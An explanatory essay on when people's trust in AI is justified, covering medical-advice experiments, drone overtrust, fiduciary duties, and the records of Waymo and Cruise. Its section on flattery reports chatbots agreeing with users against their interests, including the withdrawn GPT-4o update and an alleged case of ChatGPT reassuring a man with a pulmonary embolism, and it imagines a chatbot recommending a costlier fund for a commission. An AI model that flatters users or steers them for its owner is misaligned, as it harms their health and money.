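Some people in the Oxford trial ignored advice they should have taken, but other experiments have looked at whether people trust AI advice when it is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 people judged AI and doctors' answers to medical questions. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors then judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as accurate and the rest as inaccurate.

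In one of the experiments, 96 people each read ten exchanges without knowing who had written the answers. Most of their ratings were on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Participants' judgement | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
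| Would seek medical care afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They also rated the inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' on average, but chance could explain that difference. The study therefore does not establish that people prefer inaccurate AI advice to a doctor's, despite the suggestion in some summaries. Participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers nearly as much as the accurate ones and were about as willing to follow them.

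The study counted an answer as "inaccurate" if most of the four doctors marked it "maybe" or worse, which could include advice that was merely vague. Doctors who knew they were judging AI also marked it down. When six other doctors rated the AI's and HealthTap's answers without knowing which was which, they found no reliable difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been no worse than the human ones. Participants only imagined being the patient, so the study measured what they said they would do.

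Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how people behaved in a simulation. Participants imagined that they controlled an armed drone. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the participant could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

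| | In a laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from drone strikes, and the robot's introduction warned that it could be wrong. Murray writes in *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. That figure is a share of disagreements, so the same participant may have changed their answer in some rounds and kept it in others. People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it.

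Changing an answer was reasonable given what the participants believed. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was rating the robot so highly without any evidence that it was good at the task. They could learn little about its ability from how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an equally good robot in about 40% of rounds, if their mistakes were unrelated, and with a robot that answered at random in 50%. Over twelve rounds, that is a difference of about one disagreement.

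Participants also never learned which answers had been right. This may explain why they behaved so differently from the people in the forecasting experiments, who refused to bet on a model after seeing its errors. Chatbot users are usually more like the drone operators, since nobody shows them a list of the chatbot's past mistakes.

The participants showed automation bias, like the doctors who followed an AI's mistakes. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, such as taking a drug that a chatbot should not have suggested, or to overlook a problem that the system missed. Automation bias concerns what people do, while overtrust is the belief that a system is better than it is. A tired doctor may therefore show automation bias without overtrust if she skips a check even though she knows the program is unreliable.

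An adviser that answers at random is an extreme case. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, deferring to it just as readily would have improved people's decisions. The experiments show that people will follow a machine without evidence of its skill, which is dangerous mainly when the machine gives bad advice or nobody has tested it.

People seem more guarded when the advice is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. But Holbrook's robot gave an opinion on a factual question, whether the target was an enemy, and people changed their decisions about killing in over 60% of disagreements. A machine can therefore strongly influence a moral decision just by advising on the facts. Most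 of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a doctor to decide about an operation after hearing a program's recommendation, but that protects the patient only if the doctor would sometimes disagree with the program.

### Advice that sounds right

Without a track record to go on, people have to judge advice in some other way, and *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* suggests that they often go by whether it matches what they already expected. In that experiment, 1,502 US adults read conversations in which somebody asked for health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

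The advice was accurate in both versions of each story, whether it was intuitive or surprising. In a story about chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care. The surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because other details made a heart attack unlikely. The second story was about diet and cholesterol. The table gives average ratings across the two stories.

| | Credibility (1–5) | Should the patient follow it? (1–4) |
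|---|---|---|
| From the human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| From the AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Whether the advice sounded right affected its credibility about as much as whether it came from a human. How the advice sounded had a larger effect than its source on whether people thought the patient should follow it. The gap was 0.28 between advice that sounded right and advice that didn't, compared with about 0.15 between the nurse and either AI. The nurse's advantage may be smaller in ordinary life, because the researchers excluded participants who could not correctly say where the advice had come from.

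Surprising advice lost more credibility in the chest discomfort story (0.48 points) than in the diet story (0.20). This caution is partly sensible, because wrongly staying at home could be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening. But people would presumably also distrust surprising advice when it is correct and their intuition is wrong. The experiment could not show this, as its lead author, Asheley Landrum, acknowledged to Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. She suggested that when good advice is surprising, a chatbot should give its reasons and sources. She also noted that the mere presence of an explanation might persuade people, which is a worry if the advice is bad.

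People who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and Landrum wants to see whether it holds in another study. If it does, a medical chatbot might reach people who avoid doctors, but they would be the least likely to have anyone check what it told them.

Participants also rated each source's benevolence, giving ChatGPT an average of 4.81 out of 7 and the human nurse 5.39. The questions were about whether the source was unbiased and likely to tell the whole story, which is closer to integrity than to good intent. People therefore gave ChatGPT a fairly good score for honesty, but whether it deserves that score depends a lot on the company that runs it.

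### Whose interests the adviser serves

People who ask for advice often cannot check it, so the law places special duties on some advisers. In the United States, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must act in its clients' interest. It owes them a duty of care, which concerns the quality of the advice, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids it from putting its own interests first and requires it to disclose any conflict of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The two duties correspond fairly well to competence and good intent, although an adviser can meet the duty of loyalty without caring about the client.

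Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, come under the same rules. A customer answers questions about her savings and her tolerance for risk, and a program divides her money between funds. The firm that runs the program has duties to her, and a regulator can penalise it. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the stockbroker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over their robo-adviser. The regulator found that the program kept part of customers' money in cash, which earned money for Schwab's bank, even though the firm's own analysis had shown that this would leave customers worse off under most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

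In that case, the program invested the money as its designers intended, so its skill was not the problem. Customers needed someone to examine the design and the firm's reasons for it.

A company that offers a general chatbot usually owes its users much less. Consumer protection law applies, as do the company's own terms of use, which commonly warn users not to treat answers as professional advice. The company's duties are less clear when its chatbot recommends a particular fund to a particular person. Laws on investment advice distinguish a paid adviser who considers a client's circumstances from a publisher who offers general opinions, and a chatbot resembles both.

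A chatbot could cost a user money without stating anything false. Suppose a man asks where to invest $10,000 for ten years. Two similar funds each earn 5% a year before fees, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1%. He would end up with about $16,130 in the cheaper fund and $14,800 in the other. A chatbot whose owner earns a commission on the expensive fund could recommend it by citing true facts about its history and managers. He would lose about $1,300 and probably never know. A more capable model would not protect him and might make the recommendation more persuasive.

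Advertising creates a similar conflict of interest. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some US users. The company promised that the ads would not influence the chatbot's answers or appear near conversations about health. Users cannot confirm these promises by reading the answers, and OpenAI can change its advertising policy, whereas an investment adviser cannot end its duty of loyalty to clients just by announcing it.

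Kikuchi and colleagues note that some platforms have faced scrutiny for selling people's health data or using it to train language models. Among people who used chatbots for health, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

A company can also have reasons to keep people talking to its chatbot, as in the earlier health chatbot example. Charging a subscription weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because people cancel subscriptions they rarely use.

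Flattery is harder to deal with because users often like it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will push the chatbot towards agreement, even if nobody at the company wants that. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Such feedback can mislead developers, as in the nurse experiment, where people gave lower ratings to accurate advice when it surprised them.

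In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär describes a lawsuit against OpenAI that illustrates the possible harm. A pastor from Florida alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classified his symptoms as harmless and reinforced his decision to stay at home, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. He entered intensive care in July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. If the account is accurate, he may have found the chatbot's advice more agreeable than the correct advice he got from people around him.

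Users can test for flattery to some extent. Someone with a bad headache could describe it in one conversation, then repeat the same description in another and add that it is probably just stress. If the second answer is more relaxed, the chatbot may be responding to that opinion, although answers can also vary by chance. The test can't detect bias from advertising or commissions, because that bias would be the same in both conversations.

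*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini et al., 2024) argues that trust in an assistant is justified only if the assistant is both competent and aligned with the user, and extends the argument to the companies that develop assistants. This standard seems right for health and money, where the user often cannot detect a bad answer. It is probably too strict for trivial questions, since most people can safely take a film recommendation from a company that wants to sell them the film. It also leaves open what alignment means when what the user wants to hear differs from what would help him. A flattering chatbot would give the pastor the answer he wants in the moment, even when a good doctor would tell him to go to hospital and accept that he might be annoyed.

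Extending fiduciary duties to technology companies would be one way to give users better grounds for trust. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar, has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal data, which he calls "information fiduciaries". The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company funded by advertising would owe loyalty to both its users and its shareholders, whose interests conflict. Their objection is weaker for a health or investment chatbot that users pay for directly, because its owner can make money by giving good advice. But people who cannot afford a doctor are most likely to use free chatbots, for which the objection is stronger.

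## Waymo's driverless taxis: a strong safety record and a wary public

People can look up the safety record of a driverless taxi service, but they rarely have a record of how often a chatbot's advice has been right. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving in similar conditions.

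By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that over that distance they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than the benchmark, and 82% fewer involving any injury. Three months earlier, Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles and 94% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. With such a small count, luck could have helped, but probably not by much. A fleet that averaged 9 serious crashes over this distance would have only a 2% chance of having 3 or fewer, and even 9 would be 84% below the human benchmark.

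Injury crashes are common enough to break down by type. The totals in the last row are calculated from Waymo's percentages and include some crash types not shown in the table.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
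| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a taxi waiting at a red light. Careful driving can do less to prevent rear-end collisions than to prevent crashes at intersections.

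### How the human benchmark works

Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then has to address several ways the comparison could mislead.

Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor contact, but people do not report every crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, which gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, so human drivers may look slightly safer than they are on that measure.

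Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or the vehicles involved. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a driverless car also crashed once in 100 miles, comparing it with the one-in-200 figure would make it look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though it did as well as they did. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes.

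Some streets are also more dangerous than others. If people in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, they average 2.8. But a taxi company that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the rate people would have if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo makes this kind of correction for each small area of a city. The human benchmark also varies between cities. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

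Waymo's researchers published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the crashes of automated driving systems, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was at intersections. Peer reviewers assess whether a paper's methods are sound and its conclusions follow from its results, but they do not usually count the crashes again. The newer figures are website updates that use the same method.

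### How far to believe a company's own figures

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it does not control all of the evidence. The crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses reports from every company that files them and compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. This cannot show how often the cars crash, but the mix is consistent with the large reductions that Kusano and colleagues found at intersections.

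The mileage figures come from Waymo, but only a very large error in them would change the conclusion. If the cars had driven a tenth less than Waymo reports, they would still have had 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

Some of the gap could come from the vehicles rather than the software's driving. Waymo's cars are fairly new, while the benchmark includes old cars with worse brakes. But a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little. Waymo's taxis also travel empty between passengers, when nobody inside can be hurt. But crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82% less common, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

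Waymo's safety record is weaker evidence about places and conditions it does not cover. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the record is only slight evidence of how safely its taxis would drive in a blizzard. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

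The figures also combine many versions of the software. Combining them gives Waymo enough miles to draw statistical conclusions, but passengers ride with the current version, and an update can introduce new faults.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Waymo does not claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Deaths are so rare per mile that even hundreds of millions of miles provide little evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show whether it causes fewer deaths.

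Suppose people die at a constant rate r per mile. The chance that a fleet drives N miles without a death is then e^(−rN), which shrinks as the distance grows. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, one needs a distance at which a fleet exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 1 minus the desired confidence gives:

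miles needed without a death = −ln(1 − confidence) / death rate

Human drivers in the US have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human rate. The distance rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 578 million if there are two. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles.

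RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would cover 275 million in about 16 months. But Kalra and Paddock mainly argued that developers could not drive that far before releasing the cars to the public. That remains true, because Waymo drove most of its miles among people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

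At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Even zero deaths would therefore only just support a conclusion, and there has been at least one fatal crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Nobody suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but a count that ignores fault includes it. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

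Researchers can also compare Waymo with human drivers on less severe crashes. These happen much more often, so the comparison requires fewer miles, especially if the difference between the two rates is large, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses, so about 14 million miles without one would have given the same 95% confidence. For crashes with any injury, less than a million miles without one would have been enough.

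This approach assumes that a fleet with far fewer injuries will also have fewer deaths. That seems likely, since most of what makes a crash deadly also makes it more likely to injure. But the assumption could fail if a driverless car made a rare mistake that people almost never make, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle at full speed. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations address deaths directly, but they cover only crashes that people have had, so they cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

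A reasonable conclusion is that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, and probably kill fewer.

### Whether riding makes people comfortable

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable". Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. The wariness extended across age groups, incomes and regions.

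Only 5% had ever taken such a ride. Of those who had, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. People who already trusted driverless cars were probably more likely to book a ride, so the difference doesn't show that trying one makes people more comfortable.

Among 1,000 adults who match Pew's figures, about 50 have ridden in a driverless taxi, and 20 of them are very comfortable. Of the 950 who have not, about 48 are very comfortable. If riding never changed anyone's mind, then 20 of the 68 very comfortable people (29%) chose to ride, compared with 30 of the other 932 (3%). Very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely to ride. This is quite possible, because a nervous person can take another taxi, and people in cities with driverless taxis may have got used to seeing them.

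Riding in a driverless taxi probably affects trust too. Passengers see how the car brakes and behaves around cyclists, which could reassure people whom statistics would not. To measure this, a researcher could offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and later compare trust in the two halves. Including people who declined the ride would avoid bias from the fact that people who are already comfortable with the cars are more likely to accept.

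Even if riding does create trust, one ride is poor evidence of safety. A car that had injury crashes at ten times the human rate would still complete 99.98% of five-mile trips without one. A passenger reassured by a Waymo ride would have felt the same after a ride in that car. Her trust in Waymo would be justified, but only by its record over the other 271 million miles.

People who have never ridden in a driverless taxi mostly learn about them from the news, which covers the taxi that hit someone and not the thousands of trips that ended normally. In the forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in a model after watching it make mistakes, even when it did better than they did. News readers see little except the taxis' mistakes, without the crashes by human drivers to compare them with. This may be one reason most people in the YouGov poll thought AI was worse at driving than professionals.

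### Why "safer than average" may not be enough

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people set very high safety requirements for driverless cars, partly because they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she is much safer than the average driver would expect to be at greater risk in a car that is only slightly safer than average. The researchers also found this belief hard to change.

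Psychologists usually treat such beliefs as a bias because most people cannot be safer than the median driver, but most can be safer than the mean, since a few bad drivers raise the average number of crashes. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 crashes over several years, and 50 of those crashes involve the 10 drivers who drink or look at their phones. The mean is one crash per driver, but the other 90 average about 0.56, so they would be right to think themselves safer than average.

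Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. In the invented example, a careful driver's rate would be 56% of the benchmark, or about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, which is still three times Waymo's rate. To match Waymo, a driver would need a crash rate 82% below the benchmark, and few people can be confident that theirs is that low.

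One's own driving may also be the wrong comparison for a driverless taxi. Someone calling a taxi is choosing between a driverless car and one driven by a stranger, so she needs to know how safely taxi drivers drive. But Waymo says no public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed people to find out how much safer self-driving cars would have to be for people to accept them. Each respondent judged whether a given level of traffic risk was acceptable, either for self-driving cars or for human-driven ones. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of respondents accepted for each type of car. People tolerated self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. About half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about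 a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as the benchmark on injury crashes, which would meet the lower of those standards, at least on the streets where they drive. They fall far short of the higher one, and perhaps any car that shares the road with people would, since other drivers would keep hitting it. The comparison is rough because people's answers about a hypothetical risk may not predict what they would accept from a real taxi company.

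More people might be willing to ride if they knew and believed Waymo's figures. Some would still refuse, perhaps because betrayal aversion makes a death caused by the software seem worse to them than several deaths caused by careless drivers. A taxi driver who expects to lose his living can accept that Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and still want them off the road. The Teamsters, a US union that represents many professional drivers, has backed bills that would require a trained human in some driverless vehicles. The dispute over jobs has little to do with trust in the car's driving, but answers to a general survey question about driverless cars may reflect both concerns.

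### A child hit near a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described the crash in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car in a queue outside the school and ran into the road in front of it. A large SUV hid her from the other lane. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her. Her injuries were minor and did not require an ambulance.

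Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, it would have been more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

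Waymo's comparison begins when the girl appears. It assumes a human driver would have been going the same speed, so it compares only how fast each would have braked, where software has a clear advantage. But a careful person driving past a school at half past eight, with a queue of cars and children about, might already have slowed down. A car covers about 25 feet per second at 17 mph and about 15 feet per second at 10 mph, so a driver with slower reactions but a lower speed might have stopped in time.

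NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the regulator's investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The crash happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. At 17 mph, the car would have left the school zone only about two seconds earlier, so its speed there matters too. NHTSA is also examining whether the car kept to the posted limits.

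Many human drivers would have done worse. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. But a car can drive better than most people and still be less careful than parents would like outside a school.

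This is one of a handful of pedestrian injuries in the crash statistics, where human drivers would have caused dozens, so it is a small part of a good record. But the average doesn't show whether the cars drive more carefully around children, which a parent would probably ask about a human driver.

### School buses and a recall that did not end the problem

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The Austin school district reported that one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

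Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 software update in a report it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software also has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. This put the rule against blocking buses ahead of the more important rule about protecting children.

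Waymo identified the fault in October, installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend its service in school districts, because it believed the fix was enough.

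*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported in January that Austin's count of illegal passes had reached 24, including some after both the software update and the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine, and that their drivers were told to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

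One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. These assistants are people who help the cars in confusing situations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still loading children. Human oversight does not help much if the person gets an easy question wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo did.

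None of these violations appears in Waymo's crash figures, because nobody was hit. Crash rates are a sensible measure of overall safety, but they barely reflect a rare, dangerous behavior until it injures someone. A car that illegally passes school buses might do so dozens of times without harm and then kill a child.

When Waymo's software misapplied the rule about school buses, every car running it could make the same mistake, whereas a person who misunderstands the rule makes only one car dangerous. In October 2025, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been similar incidents before the one on video. A power cut in San Francisco that December showed the same weakness in a less dangerous form, when many of Waymo's cars blocked streets at once and the company had to suspend its service. A company can correct shared software in every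 car within days, which is an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be retrained, but only if the correction works.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and citations depend on a camera recording the car and the police acting on the recording.

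Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. If that was also true the previous autumn, the 12 citations in about seven weeks amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need the whole fleet's rate of violations per encounter before and after it, and a comparable rate for human drivers on the same streets. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo reviewed information about how often people pass school buses, but its recall report does not include those figures.

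## Cruise in 2023: a crash, an incomplete account to regulators and a lost permit

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates partly because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but incomplete reports can mislead everyone who uses them. In October 2023, Cruise, the other company running driverless taxis in San Francisco, reported that one of its cars had hit a woman but left out that the car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended the permit that let Cruise carry passengers without a driver.

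Most of the detailed evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with officials and reporters, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators.

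### The crash, step by step

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The table gives Exponent's timings, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

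| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| +1.83 | It moves off again |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

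The Nissan's human driver caused the first impact and then fled. Police found that driver most at fault, though they also cited the woman for a traffic violation. She survived with severe injuries.

It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking by then to avoid her. A human driver would probably not have reacted in time. But *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid her, and that its software failed to recognise that another car was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane. Exponent agreed that this failure contributed to the collision, but thought the collision might have been unavoidable anyway. By Exponent's own figures, however, the car would probably have stopped in time if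 it had begun braking within two seconds of the Nissan's impact, which is a long time for software, though not for a driver surprised at night.

The car's second movement is harder to excuse. Cruise's software chose its response to a crash partly by the location of the impact, making an emergency stop if it was frontal and pulling over to the outermost lane if it was on the side. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the car drove on.

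A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not continued without investigating. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving.

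### What Cruise told regulators and the press

Early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved otherwise, and its leaders focused on correcting the story. Shortly after midnight, its press team drafted a line for reporters, which the team believed at the time, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

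At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues in the company's crisis chat that the car had moved with the woman under it. By about 7 a.m., more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, had been in meetings where this was discussed. The table shows what Cruise then told people outside the company.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | Full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The "complete stop" line, and a clip that ended as the Cruise car reached her | Cruise did not show it to them |
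| NHTSA | A video that kept stalling, with no mention of the dragging | Sent that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video whose contents are in dispute, with no mention of the dragging | Sent 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call, with no mention of the dragging | Sent 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, and answers to their questions about the second movement | Shown that afternoon |

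Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video at the briefings and wait for questions. The car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA. But the engineer playing the video had a poor internet connection, and the NHTSA officials did not see all of it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise sent them the video less than three hours later.

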